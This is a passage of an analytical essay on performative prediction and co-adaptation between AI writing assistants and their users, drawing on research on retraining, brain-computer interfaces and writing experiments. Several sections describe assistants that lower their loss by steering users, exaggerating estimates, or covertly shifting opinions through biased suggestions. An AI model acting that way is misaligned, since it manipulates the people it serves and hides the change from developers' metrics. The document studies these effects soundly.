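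The result looks different if the developer compares each release only with the one before. Moving from 0 to 2 fits the current users perfectly and cuts the loss from 2 to 0. The users then react, and the loss rises to 0.5. The next release cuts it to 0 again, and the users' reaction raises it to 0.125. Over all the rounds, learning reduces the loss by about 2.67 and steering increases it by about 0.67. The total is still a fall of 2, but the users' reactions now appear only to have raised the loss. Both calculations are correct. Steering's contribution to the fall shows up only when the developer compares the latest assistant with users as they were before the first release, and few developers are likely to have kept the data for that.

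Steering is also broader than preference shaping. If the loss is whether the user makes a correction, *D*(θ) includes everything that affects corrections. The bracket can be negative because the assistant led users to write clearer requests, stop reading the drafts or leave the product. Clearer requests are usually welcome, so steering isn't always bad. Changes with other causes, such as a new manager who asks for longer reports, affect the log but are not part of the distribution map.

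In the formality example, the stable model is also the optimal one. In the next example it isn't. Suppose users' targets have a mean of 0 whatever the assistant does, but a variance of 4 − 2θ, for θ between 0 and 1. Half of the users might want a plainer style than average and half a more formal one, and a slightly formal assistant draws the two camps closer together. With squared mismatch as the loss, the average loss is the squared distance from the mean plus the variance:

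PR(θ) = θ² + 4 − 2θ = 3 + (1 − θ)².

| Assistant | Risk on users as they were under θ = 0 | Change when users react | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 (stable) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| θ = 1 (optimal) | 5 | −2 | 3 |

The optimal assistant fits the original users worse than the stable one, with a risk of 5 instead of 4. It does better overall only because it makes people more alike, so the whole gain comes from steering them. This can happen even when the conditions of the retraining theorem hold. If the two camps are of equal size and equally far from the mean, ε is about 0.71 and γ/β is 1, so retraining converges to the stable model. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that, if the loss is strongly convex, stable and optimal models lie within 2*L*ε/γ of each other, where *L* is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data, so the two nearly coincide when people hardly react.

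Perdomo and colleagues also consider predictions of a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose an assistant estimates the chance that a user wants a table. The true chance is 70%, plus one tenth of the amount by which the estimate exceeds 50%. The stable estimate is 72.2%, which is exactly right once the user has reacted. The optimal estimate under squared loss is 75%, although the true chance is then only 72.5%. The assistant minimizes its loss by exaggerating, because this makes the user a little more predictable.

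How the developer chooses the model determines whether steering can influence the choice. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) explains that training on historical data optimizes only the learning term. Randomized tests of live versions can optimize both terms together. In the example with two camps, retraining on logs always returns to θ = 0, even from θ = 1. A developer who tested both versions on separate groups of users, for long enough that the users reacted, would measure a loss of 4 for θ = 0 and 3 for θ = 1, and would keep θ = 1. The test would correctly show that the new version had a lower loss, but the developer would be wrong to infer that it fit the original users better.

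This resembles Goodhart's law, but *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) cautions against treating the theory as a mere repackaging of that law. The two-camp example supports the caution, because the users change while the mismatch still measures the same thing as before.

### Why data from a stable assistant can't show the shift

Once the assistant in the formality example reaches 4, users want 4, and retraining on their data returns 4 again. The assistant would also be stable, and its log would look the same, with a second group of users who had wanted 4 all along and whose preferences don't respond to the assistant. Stability is therefore not evidence either way about whether users moved.

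Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because data collected at a stable point give the developer no reason to change the model. The developer can easily check stability by fitting a new model to current data and seeing whether it does any better. Optimality is much harder to check, since data collected under one model generally don't show how people would respond to another.

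Hardt shows that while the assistant is still changing, dividing an update by the previous one gives the strength of the feedback. In the example, the assistant moved from 0 to 2 and then from 2 to 3, so the feedback is 1/2 = 0.5. The part of the target that doesn't depend on the assistant is 2 − 0.5 × 0 = 2. Two rounds are therefore enough to work out where the users began and where the process will end. At the stable point, both updates are zero, so the ratio is undefined.

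The method works only if *s* and *b* stay constant. If fashions change, or users become more suggestible over time, the ratio mixes these effects with the feedback. A real assistant also changes in hundreds of ways at once, and every measurement is noisy. The calculation shows that early versions and their data are worth keeping, but I don't expect it to settle the question for a commercial product.

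Deliberately varying the outputs would help more. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review research on when past data can reveal the effect of predictions on outcomes. This requires a record of the model's predictions, and it works if, for example, the predictions included some randomness. It can fail if each prediction was a smooth function of the input, with no randomness. If an assistant always writes monthly summaries in the same formal style and users approve, the log isn't enough to tell whether they wanted formal summaries anyway or have got used to them.

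### How far a developer can move people

Hardt and colleagues define performative power as the most that a firm could change its users, on average, through any action open to it. Let *z*(*u*) be the data of user *u* as things stand, and *z_f*(*u*) the data the same user would produce if the firm took action *f*. Then

*P* = the largest value, over all actions *f*, of the average over users of E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z_f*(*u*))].

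In the formality example, if the assistant now writes at 0 and the developer could set it anywhere up to 4, the developer's power over users' targets is 2. Power depends on which outcome is measured, since a firm may have great power over how often people check its outputs but very little over what they want.

Power limits what steering can gain. Hardt and colleagues prove that a model trained on historical data has a performative risk at most 4*LP* above the optimum, where *L* is again the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data, so a firm with no power gains nothing by steering. Measuring *P* exactly would require trying every possible action, but testing a single action gives a lower bound. For web search, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite online experiments in which consistently ranking a result lower distorted traffic to the top position by as much as 66%.

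Personalization increases this power in the model that Hardt and colleagues analyze. People in the model change their data to earn a favorable decision, such as a better ranking, as long as the decision is worth more to them than the effort. A single threshold for everyone mostly moves people who are just short of it. A firm that can set a separate threshold for each person can demand the largest change that each is willing to make. The firm's power shrinks as people's outside options improve, and falls to zero at equilibrium when two firms offer perfect substitutes.

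These results apply to assistants only by analogy. The editor isn't trying to pass a test, and may drift toward formal reports without noticing. An assistant that has stored years of preferences is also hard to replace with a rival, so competition probably protects users less than it does in the model.

### Where the theory fits corrections badly

The retraining theorem applies only to a bowl-shaped loss, and yes-or-no corrections don't give one. Suppose all users in the formality example share the same target and correct an output only if it misses by more than 1. After they react to an assistant θ, the gap is |2 − 0.5θ|, which is at most 1 for every θ from 2 to 6. Every assistant in that range has a correction rate of zero, so all of them are stable and optimal. But users end up wanting a formality of 3 with the assistant at 2, and 5 with the assistant at 6. The assistant the developer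 ends up with depends on the starting point and on how the training method breaks ties between equally good fits.

Part of the theory still applies to yes-or-no outcomes. Hardt shows that if a model predicts the probability of such an outcome and the developer trains it with logistic loss, retraining can follow the same simple path as in the formality example, with log-odds in place of formality. But this result is about a model that predicts corrections, and a model that predicts corrections accurately doesn't necessarily avoid them.

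Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, remove most of the theorem's conditions by accepting a random mixture of models as a solution. They study "no-regret" algorithms, which update a model after each new piece of data. Over many rounds, the average loss of such an algorithm exceeds that of the best single model in hindsight by an amount that shrinks toward zero. They prove that if a developer runs one of these algorithms and then picks at random among the versions it produced, the mixture is approximately stable, however people react. In the example where retraining alternates between 0 and 1, fitting each new model to the entire history instead produces versions that approach ½, and their mixture is stable.

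The proof covers any bounded loss for which a no-regret algorithm of the required kind exists. Farina and Perdomo give algorithms for convex losses, including squared error and logistic loss. A raw count of corrections is not convex, so a developer would have to train on a convex substitute. With that qualification, stability is easy to reach. But Farina and Perdomo cite worst cases in which stable solutions have the highest possible performative risk, so stability does not guarantee a good model. We should expect the correction rate to level off under continual updates whether or not the users have changed.

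The basic distribution map also has no memory, so deploying the same model in January and in June must produce the same data. If the developer in the formality example set the assistant back to 0, users' targets would return to 2 at once under this map. Nor can the map describe an editor who slowly gets used to 900-word reports from an assistant that never changes. Other versions of the theory let the data depend on people's current state as well as the model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) does this for models that retrain on the outputs people choose to keep.

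Farina and Perdomo extend their result to data that depend on the whole history of deployments, again without assuming anything about how they depend on it. The result guarantees that no fixed model would have had a noticeably lower average loss on the data that actually arose. It doesn't cover the data that would have arisen if the developer had deployed the fixed model from the beginning, which is the comparison needed to tell whether the assistant changed its users.

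Finally, developers often try an assistant on some users before they release it to everyone. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) ask how well results from the first group carry over to the second when both react to the model. They prove upper bounds on the error. These bounds grow, and so guarantee less about other people, as a larger share of the sample changes in response to the model. In the worst case, the sample fulfills the model's predictions while the wider population does the opposite. For instance, early testers might come to like an assistant's formal style, while later users come to dislike it and correct it more often.

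Rodemann and colleagues apply the bounds to records of 60,147 people in Germany who had lost their jobs. Within two weeks, 1,816 of them, or 3%, had changed in at least one recorded characteristic. Under the bound, the error of a model retrained on the changed data could be about 0.3 units of logistic loss higher in the population than in the sample (guessing 50% every time gives a loss of 0.69). Sampling error accounts for 0.01 of this, and the 3% who changed account for the other 0.29. The real gap could be much smaller, because the bound covers the worst case. Rodemann and colleagues present the calculation only as an illustration, since a real application would need records of past predictions, which are rarely available.

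Under these bounds, the model fitted before anyone has reacted has the tightest guarantee. Later rounds of data still help estimate how strongly people respond. An assistant's developer would therefore benefit from recording how people write and what they ask for before they start using it, and from keeping that record even when newer data seem to make it obsolete.

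## When user and assistant both adapt

An assistant can update its memory after every correction while its user slowly gets used to its style. Researchers call this co-adaptation because each side changes in response to the other. A falling correction rate suggests that what the assistant produces and what the user accepts are getting closer, but it doesn't show how much each side has changed.

### Why the gap doesn't reveal who moved

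Put the user's target and the assistant's output on one scale of formality. The user starts at 0 and the assistant at 10. In each round, the target moves a fraction *a* of the way toward the output, and the output moves a fraction *b* of the way toward the target. If the gap was *g*, it is now

*g* − *ag* − *bg* = (1 − *a* − *b*)*g*.

Only the sum of *a* and *b* affects the gap. Suppose the sum is 0.3 and the user corrects any output that misses the target by more than 2. Over five rounds, a gap of 10 shrinks to 7, 4.9, 3.43, 2.40 and 1.68. The user corrects the first five outputs but not the sixth, whether the assistant, the user or both moved.

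| Who moves | *a* | *b* | User after five rounds | Assistant after five rounds | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the assistant | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| Only the user | 0.3 | 0 | 8.32 | 10 | 1.68 |
| Both equally | 0.15 | 0.15 | 4.16 | 5.84 | 1.68 |

In general, the user covers a share *a*/(*a* + *b*) of the distance the two have closed, and the history of the gap does not depend on that share. The same history even fits a user who moves away from the assistant. With *a* = −0.1 and *b* = 0.4, the user moves to −2.77 and the assistant follows to −1.09, which again leaves a gap of 1.68.

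A log of corrections contains less information than the gap itself. Even a developer who knew the starting gap and the user's tolerance could work out from this log only that *a* + *b* lies between about 0.275 and 0.331. Edit distances would give the sum more exactly, but they wouldn't give *a* and *b* separately.

Old drafts are more useful. If the assistant's style is the same in June as it was in January, the user must have changed. But drafts can also get plainer because the user's requests have become clearer. Reliably separating the assistant's adaptation from the user's takes an experiment that deliberately changes one side, for example by resetting the assistant's memory.

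### A model of writers and language models

The example above has one user with nothing to hold them in place. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, model many authors at once and give each of them a preferred style that never changes. A style is a set of proportions, such as how often an author uses particular words or sentence constructions. In each round, the author's style *p* and the style *q* of the model they use change as follows:

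new *p* = (1 − α)*p* + α[(1 − λ)*r* + λ*q*]

new *q* = β*q* + (1 − β)[ρ*p* + (1 − ρ)*P*]

The second line uses the author's new style. The other symbols are:

- *r*, the author's fixed preferred style
- α, how quickly the author's writing changes
- λ, the author's conformity, meaning how strongly the model's style pulls on them compared with their own preference
- β, how much of its old style the model keeps at each update
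- *P*, the weighted average style of all authors
- ρ, the degree of personalization, meaning how much the model learns from this author instead of from everyone.

Thejaswi and colleagues compare three arrangements. In the first, everyone shares a model that never changes (β = 1). In the second, everyone shares a model that the developer keeps retraining on what authors write (β below 1 and ρ = 0). In the third, each author has a personal model that starts from a common default and then learns partly from that author and partly from the whole population (ρ above 0).

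All three settle down, at an exponential rate. Writing *q*₀ for the model default, *q*\* and *P*\* for the final values of *q* and *P*, and η for (1 − λ)/(1 − ρλ), they end here:

| Arrangement | Author's final style | Model's final style | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shared model | (1 − λ)*r* + λ*q*₀ | *q*₀ | α > 0 |
| Retrained shared model | (1 − λ)*r* + λ*q*\* | *q*\*, an average of all authors' preferred styles | α > 0, β < 1, λ < 1 |
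| Personalized models | η*r* + (1 − η)*P*\* | ρη*r* + (1 − ρη)*P*\* | α > 0, β < 1, λ < 1 |

In a simple example of the formulas, style is one number, the share of sentences with formal wording. Ana prefers 10%, Ben prefers 50%, and the model default is 90%. Ana and Ben both start out writing as they prefer, have a conformity of 0.5, and count equally in the average.

| Arrangement | Ana | Ben | Model | Difference between them |
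|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before using a model | 10% | 50% | 90% | 40 points |
| Fixed shared model | 50% | 70% | 90% | 20 points |
| Retrained shared model | 20% | 40% | 30% | 20 points |
| Personalized models, ρ = ⅔ | 15% | 45% | 20% for Ana, 40% for Ben | 30 points |
| Personalized models, ρ = 1 | 10% | 50% | 10% for Ana, 50% for Ben | 40 points |

Conformity, λ, determines how much of their own preference authors give up. With a fixed shared model, the difference between two equally conformist authors shrinks to 1 − λ of its original size, which is half here. Authors whose preference differs from the default end exactly at the default only if they conform completely (λ = 1). Rewards for standard writing, such as approval from reviewers or institutions, would push λ toward 1.

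Retraining the shared model removes the influence of the default. The model in the example ends at 30%, halfway between Ana's and Ben's preferences, and would have ended there from any starting point. (In performative prediction, this state is called performatively stable.) Ana and Ben are still only 20 points apart, because retraining changes where people converge but not how closely, as long as everyone conforms equally. If some users conform less than others, the model settles closer to their preferences. For example, if Ana's conformity rises to 0.9 while Ben's stays at 0.5, the model settles at 43%, with Ana at 40% and Ben at 47%.

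Personalization keeps people further apart than a shared model does. For equally conformist authors, it multiplies the final differences by 1/(1 − ρλ), which is 1.5 in the example with ρ = ⅔. Ana and Ben still each move five points toward the other, because their personal models also learn from the population. Only complete personalization (ρ = 1) leaves them where they began.

This is hard to see from the gap between Ana and her model. With ρ = ⅔, the gap falls from 80 points to 5 because the model moves 70 points and Ana moves 5. With the fixed shared model, it falls from 80 to 40 because Ana moves 40 points.

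Thejaswi and colleagues also ran 100 simulations, each following 100 authors with ten style features for 200 rounds. They measured diversity as the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between pairs of authors, which is zero when two styles are identical. Diversity started at about 0.175 and ended at 0.057 with ρ = 0, 0.095 with ρ = ⅔ and 0.171 with ρ = 1. With ρ = ⅔, the personal models quickly came to resemble their own authors, so a developer who checked only how well each model matched its user would have missed the loss of almost half the original variety among authors.

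### Whether people return to their own style

In the simulations, diversity fell below its final level after about five rounds and then partly recovered. The early drop happened because every personal model starts from the same default and pulls its user toward that default before it has learned much about them.

Suppose Ana has a completely personalized model, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. After three rounds, 25% of her sentences are formal, compared with 27% of the model's. The gap has shrunk from 80 points to 2, so she has probably stopped correcting the model, but her writing is 15 points more formal than she would like. Over the following rounds, she and the model drift down to 10%, with hardly any gap between them.

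She returns only because her preference *r* stays at 10% throughout. If she had no such anchor (λ = 1), she and the model would stay wherever they met, as in the case from the beginning, with *a* = α and *b* = (1 − α)(1 − β). The formulas for retrained and personalized models exclude complete conformity. In practice, the outcome depends on whether people have lasting preferences about the thing in question. An editor who has written 400-word reports for twenty years probably does. Someone who has never written a report may not, and an assistant that starts at 900 words could determine what they come to prefer.

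If we treat *r* as the author's target, no preference shaping takes place in this model, and people simply write differently from how they would like to. In a further part of the analysis, authors choose how much to conform by weighing how well readers receive standard prose against the drawback of not sounding like themselves and the value of standing out. With weights of 3, 1 and 1, each author gives up two-thirds of the distance between their own style and the norm, although all of them would be better off giving up only half. They conform too much because each author's distinctiveness also makes the others stand out, and nobody takes that benefit to others into account. This result assumes a fixed shared model and authors who differ from it in unrelated ways. If two authors deviate from the norm in the same direction, one author's conformity can make the other more distinctive.

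Thejaswi and colleagues did not estimate any of these quantities from real writing, and their model leaves out coworkers, reading and everything else that shapes how people write. The model shows which outcomes are possible, but not how much actual users adapt.

### What happens when a person and a decoder learn together

Studies of human-AI collaboration seldom track how both the person and the AI adapt. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reviewed 50 works and found mutual adaptation in only seven. Only 11 observed people beyond a single episode. Engineers who build devices controlled by electrical signals from the muscles or brain have more experience with mutual adaptation. These devices use a decoder, an algorithm that turns the signals into commands such as "move the cursor left". The decoder can adjust to the person's signals, and the person can learn to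 produce signals that are easier to decode.

People compensate surprisingly well for a poor decoder. *Effect of User Practice on Prosthetic Finger Control* describes an earlier experiment in which three decoding algorithms differed in accuracy on recorded muscle signals but performed about equally well when people used them live. People can adjust to a decoder's mistakes during live use, which tests on recorded signals don't capture. Hahne, Markovic and Farina (2017), in *User adaptation in Myoelectric Man-Machine Interfaces*, disturbed the muscle signals of ten able-bodied people and one amputee. On recordings, the disturbance affected two types of decoder similarly. In live use, where people could adapt, it seems to have affected the type that translates signals into continuous movement less than the recordings suggested.

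Abu-Rmileh, Zakkay and colleagues (2019) tried to separate the human's learning from the machine's in *Co-adaptive Training Improves Efficacy*. Participants wore scalp electrodes and played a video game by imagining squeezing a ball with their left or right hand. A decoder predicted which hand they were imagining, and a correct prediction aimed a laser at an enemy spaceship. Accuracy was the share of trials in which the player destroyed the spaceship.

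Everyone had the same training on the first day, when the researchers updated the decoder after each run. They dropped the three of the 21 people whose accuracy was below 70% at the end of that day, and randomly divided the rest into two groups of nine. For the next three days, one group kept their decoders from the first day, while people in the other group got a new decoder after every run, trained on their two latest runs.

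| | Frozen decoder | Updated decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the end of day 1 | 80.1% | 75.3% |
| Change from the start of day 2 to the end of day 4 | −2.3% | +11.3% |
| Average change from one run to the next within a day | +0.03% | +2.5% |

The two groups' changes differed significantly (*p* = 0.023), though on a one-tailed test, which counts only a difference in the expected direction. Both groups lost accuracy from one day to the next, perhaps because the electrodes sat slightly differently or people were in a different state. Only the group with updated decoders made up for these losses during the day.

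Three days of practice with an unchanging decoder produced no measurable gain in the frozen group, but this doesn't show that the people in the updated group learned nothing. The difference of 13.6 between the groups is the effect of updating the decoder, including whatever the updates did to the people. Abu-Rmileh and colleagues argue that the people in the updated group changed as well. Each new decoder learned from the same amount of data as the one before, so they attribute the improvement to changes in brain activity. That is plausible, but a new decoder can also help by allowing for electrodes that have shifted. In terms of the earlier formula, freezing the decoder measures *a* when *b* is 0, and *a* may be different when *b* is positive. The groups were also small, and the updated group started lower, so it had more room to improve.

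People can learn a great deal with a decoder that rarely changes if they have enough time. *Neural correlates of user learning during long-term BCI training* (Tortora, Beraldo and colleagues, 2022) describes one man with a severe muscle-wasting condition who trained for a competition in which players use brain signals to steer a vehicle through a virtual race. He trained about twice a week for roughly eight months in total, with a year's break in the middle. His team recalibrated the decoder four times in the first two months and rarely after that. His performance improved significantly, and he won gold at both events he entered. He was one unusually motivated person, but his case suggests that the flat result over three days partly reflects how short that experiment was.

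How fast one side changes also affects how well the other learns. According to the review *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces*, fully retraining a decoder every day disrupts the user's learning, while occasional updates let people develop much the same skill as with a fixed decoder. *Model and experiments to optimize co-adaptation in a simplified myoelectric control system* reports a related trade-off in simulations of muscle control, where a machine that adapted slowly left the adjustment slow and incomplete, and one that adapted fast amplified noise.

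The review adds that a system can become unstable if the person's and the algorithm's learning rates don't suit each other. The formula for the gap gives a simple version of this, in which the two overshoot each other if *a* + *b* is above 1. If each moves all the way to where the other just was, they swap places forever, and if the sum exceeds 2, the gap grows. An editor and an assistant overshoot each other when, for example, the editor starts asking for formal reports to suit the assistant just as the assistant has learned to write plain ones.

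Two-way learning isn't always necessary for good performance. In *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015) show mathematically that, under their assumptions, two-way learning can't beat the best possible fixed decoder combined with a user who learns to use it perfectly. With a writing assistant, too, the user's adjustment alone may be enough to produce an excellent score.

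### The same performance from different users

Designers can also influence how the person adapts. In *Predicting and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, Madduri, Yamagami and colleagues had 14 people steer a cursor toward a moving target by tensing their forearm muscles while the decoder adapted to them. They modeled the person and the decoder as two players in a cooperative game, each trying to reduce the tracking error and their own effort. They varied how fast the decoder learned and how heavily its training penalized strong amplification of the muscle signals, which counted as the decoder's effort.

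*Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Madduri, 2024) reports that the effort penalty changed how hard the users worked but not how well they tracked the target. This is possible because cursor speed is the muscle signal multiplied by the decoder's amplification, so a user who produces a signal of 1 with twofold amplification moves the cursor as fast as a user who produces a signal of 2 with no amplification. A designer who looked only at tracking error would not know that the second user was working twice as hard.

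The team sees this influence as useful. Sam Burden, one of its leaders, suggests in *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* (Gillam, 2026) that a rehabilitation device could draw out muscle activity that patients find hard to produce when asked. A therapist and a patient would agree on that goal beforehand, whereas users of a writing assistant usually haven't agreed to any change in how they write.

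Even with a complete record of the muscle signals and the decoder's settings, it is hard to establish how the user changed. The researchers fitted a linear rule that predicts a person's muscle signals from the positions of the target and cursor. They refitted the rule in successive short windows, with the decoder constant within each, and treated changes in the rule as user adaptation. Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, proves that different users can produce exactly the same series of fitted rules. The proof compares a user who never changes with one who changes constantly but whose changes cancel out within each window.

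The second user is rather contrived. A more realistic mistake, which Waggoner also discusses, is to think someone has changed when only their circumstances have. Suppose the editor has a fixed habit of cutting any report longer than 600 words to 400 and leaving all other reports alone. When the assistant writes 900 words, the editor cuts 500. When it writes 580, the editor cuts nothing and seems to have become far more lenient, although the habit is the same. Waggoner suggests adding small random changes to the decoder, so that researchers can see how the user responds to changes the user didn't cause.

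### How far the comparison with language assistants holds

Brain-controlled speech interfaces for people who can't speak are the closest comparison to language assistants, because many combine a decoder with a language model that fills in likely words. A more accurate sentence may therefore come from clearer brain signals, a better decoder or better predictions from the language model. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of these devices, recommends that researchers report user-driven and model-driven improvement separately. The developer of an assistant with memory has the same difficulty telling what caused an improvement when the underlying model, the memory and the user's requests all change in the same month.

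The main difference is that the researchers in the spaceship game knew on every trial which hand the player was supposed to imagine. Players could change their brain signals but not the correct answer, so higher accuracy always meant that the device's output matched the instruction more often. The human learning in these studies therefore resembles an editor learning to write clearer requests rather than coming to prefer longer reports, so we can't use it to estimate how quickly users' tastes change.

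The logic of the frozen-decoder experiment applies to assistants better than its numbers do. Freezing the assistant would show how people adapt to one that stays the same, just as freezing the decoder did. But people might adapt less to an assistant that also adapts to them, because they would have less reason to change, or they might adapt more, if they trusted an assistant that seemed to know them.

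## Experiments on how AI suggestions change what people write and think

In most experiments on AI writing help, the assistant is frozen: it keeps no memory of the user and receives no updates during the study. Any change in opinions or habits must therefore be a change in the user. However, many of the experiments measure only the text, and a suggestion can change a text without changing the writer's mind. For example, an editor may accept a formal sentence in one report and still prefer plain sentences.

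### Changes in the text

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three LLMs 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, and an expert's comments on each. The LLMs' revisions changed the meaning more than the students' own revisions had, and shifted the essays in a common direction. The meaning changed significantly even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for such cars, because the benefits didn't outweigh the drawbacks. After a Claude model edited the grammar, the conclusion was that the country was not ready "until we can implement them efficiently". The student had no part in the edit, so the student's opinion can't explain the difference.

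In a second experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. Of these, 55 were chosen at random and allowed to use an LLM however they liked, and about half of the 55 had it write much of the essay. This heavy use was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. This is weak evidence that the LLM caused the neutrality, because participants chose how much to use it, and people without a firm view may have relied on it more. Heavy users were also more likely to say that their essay was less creative and not in their voice, though they still submitted it.

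*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) reports an early controlled experiment in which 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote four short texts in English. Three were about a favorite food, a celebrity and a festival, and the fourth asked their boss for two weeks' leave. Some participants wrote unaided, while others saw autocomplete suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o. The researchers converted each text into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how closely the lists matched (1 is a perfect match).

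The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. Suggestions made Indian writers' texts more similar to Americans' unaided texts by 0.22 standard deviations, and American writers' texts more similar to Indians' unaided texts by 0.12. A program trained to guess the writer's country from the leave requests alone was right 83% of the time without suggestions and 60% with them. The main test treats 6,960 pairs of texts as independent although only 118 people wrote them, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

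Indian participants accepted 25% of the suggestions in an average task, against 19% for Americans. The higher rate is weak evidence that the tool suited Indians better, because the first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, the first festival was always Christmas, and no Indian participant ended up writing about the first celebrity it suggested. Agarwal and colleagues point to earlier findings that non-native speakers get more use out of English suggestions and that non-Western users trust AI more. Indians also modified suggestions in more of their tasks (63.5% against 59.4%), but that difference is within the likely sampling error.

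People also accepted a larger share of suggestions as they wrote, from 9% in the first third of a task to 16% in the last. The researchers think that suggestions may improve as the model gets more text to work from. By then, writers who had accepted early suggestions may also have been writing the kind of text the model would continue in the same way. Three Indian texts written with suggestions named sushi as the favorite food, and none written without suggestions did. The experiment didn't measure food preferences, so those three writers may like sushi best or may have accepted the suggestion because it was quicker than typing.

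People can also adopt parts of a suggestion without copying it. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) had 47 people read a short story and complete two writing tasks about it, one with an AI suggestion and one without. They compared every response with the suggestion for that task, even if the writer had not seen it. The responses written without the suggestion are a necessary baseline because any two texts about the same story will have something in common.

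| Similarity to the AI suggestion | Had not seen it | Had seen it | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in common | 0.093 | 0.108 | 0.050 |
| Structure | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.029 |
| Overall meaning | 0.642 | 0.676 | 0.086 |
| Positive or negative tone | 0.040 | 0.092 | 0.004 |

The increases are small, and Welzel and Vincent treat them as exploratory because they tested several related measures. Most of the effect came from the task in which the suggestion was a complete answer. In the other task, where people saw only bullet points, only the measure of tone rose significantly. Of the 47 participants, 28 indicated that they would have answered differently without the suggestion.

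### Preferring the AI's version of one's own opinion

Haste is a poor explanation for accepting an AI's suggestion when people have already done the work themselves. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 UK adults to respond to three political propositions each. For each proposition, participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. A model that the researchers had not biased (Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT) then wrote another paragraph from either the rating, the reasons or the participant's own paragraph. The researchers asked participants to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and then to choose which version they would rather use to explain that opinion to someone.

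Participants edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and most edits were minor. They preferred it to their own in 63.0% of the 4,503 cases and preferred their own in 15.7%. In 52.1% of the cases where they chose the AI's version, or about a third of all cases, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did.

The models may have found better words for opinions people already held, in which case a low edit rate is a sign of good service. Many people know what they think before they can put it well. In a blind comparison, 10,017 readers rated the AI-assisted paragraphs 9.5 points clearer and 23.4 points more informative on 100-point scales. The effects were largest for people whose own writing was weakest.

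The other reading is that the AI's paragraph replaced the writer's view with a somewhat different one that the writer was willing to endorse. Readers thought the same people held more extreme opinions (by 4.5 points) and were more confident (by 7.8 points) when they had used AI. Most participants said they didn't want AI to make their views seem more extreme. They also tended to prefer the AI's version even when the model had received only their rating, such as 80 out of 100 for agreement, so it had to supply the reasons itself.

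The most useful evidence for choosing between these explanations is how well readers' impressions of the writers matched what the writers reported about themselves. The impressions became less accurate, whereas better wording alone should have made them more accurate. Self-reports can be wrong, but this result makes it hard to believe that the models only improved the wording. Both explanations can still be partly right, because a model's paragraph can be clearer than the writer's own and also overstate the writer's view.

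Either reading could hold even if nobody changed their mind, because the analysis compares how readers saw the writers, not what the writers believed before and after. Some participants may have come to hold the stronger view. Others may have noticed the exaggeration and let it pass, which would be tolerance rather than preference shaping. Someone who wants to win an argument may even want a paragraph more forceful than their opinion, and the AI's version would then be closer to what they wanted to write than to what they believed.

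Röttger and colleagues tested pop-up notices with 669 new writers, and some of the notices said that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme. The notices had no measurable effect on how often people edited or how often they preferred the AI's version. In another study with 769 writers, the researchers told the models to preserve the writer's stance, which didn't significantly help. They then had the models produce several paragraphs and used two trained predictors to pick the one that best matched how extreme the writer's own text would seem. This cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4. It also reduced how often writers preferred the AI's version from 58.9% to 48.8%, so a developer who chose between the two systems by acceptance would pick the one that exaggerates more. The more faithful paragraphs had also lost some of the clarity and confidence that people liked.

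### Changes in attitudes

To find out whether a writer's opinion has changed, researchers have to ask about it separately from the text. In a 2023 experiment, more than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some with an AI assistant that the researchers had slanted toward one answer. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that participants who had this assistant were twice as likely to argue for its side as people who wrote alone, and significantly more likely to say afterward that they held that opinion.

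*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026, *Science Advances*) reports two follow-up experiments. Dolan (2026) describes the work in detail in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. One group wrote alone. A second saw autocomplete phrases of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favor testing. A third read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without autocomplete.

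On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the biased autocomplete ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position than people who wrote alone. The list of arguments shifted people less. So new information can explain only part of the shift, and something about writing with the suggestions must explain the rest.

In the second experiment, researchers measured how individuals changed by recording the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before asking them to write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4's suggestions leaned liberal or conservative, depending on the topic. People who saw them moved from their earlier positions toward the AI's, while the control group did not. Neither warning people about the bias before the task nor explaining it immediately afterward reduced the shift.

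Most participants didn't notice the influence. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced. People who find an assistant's output reasonable have little reason to correct it, so complaints are unlikely to reveal this kind of influence.

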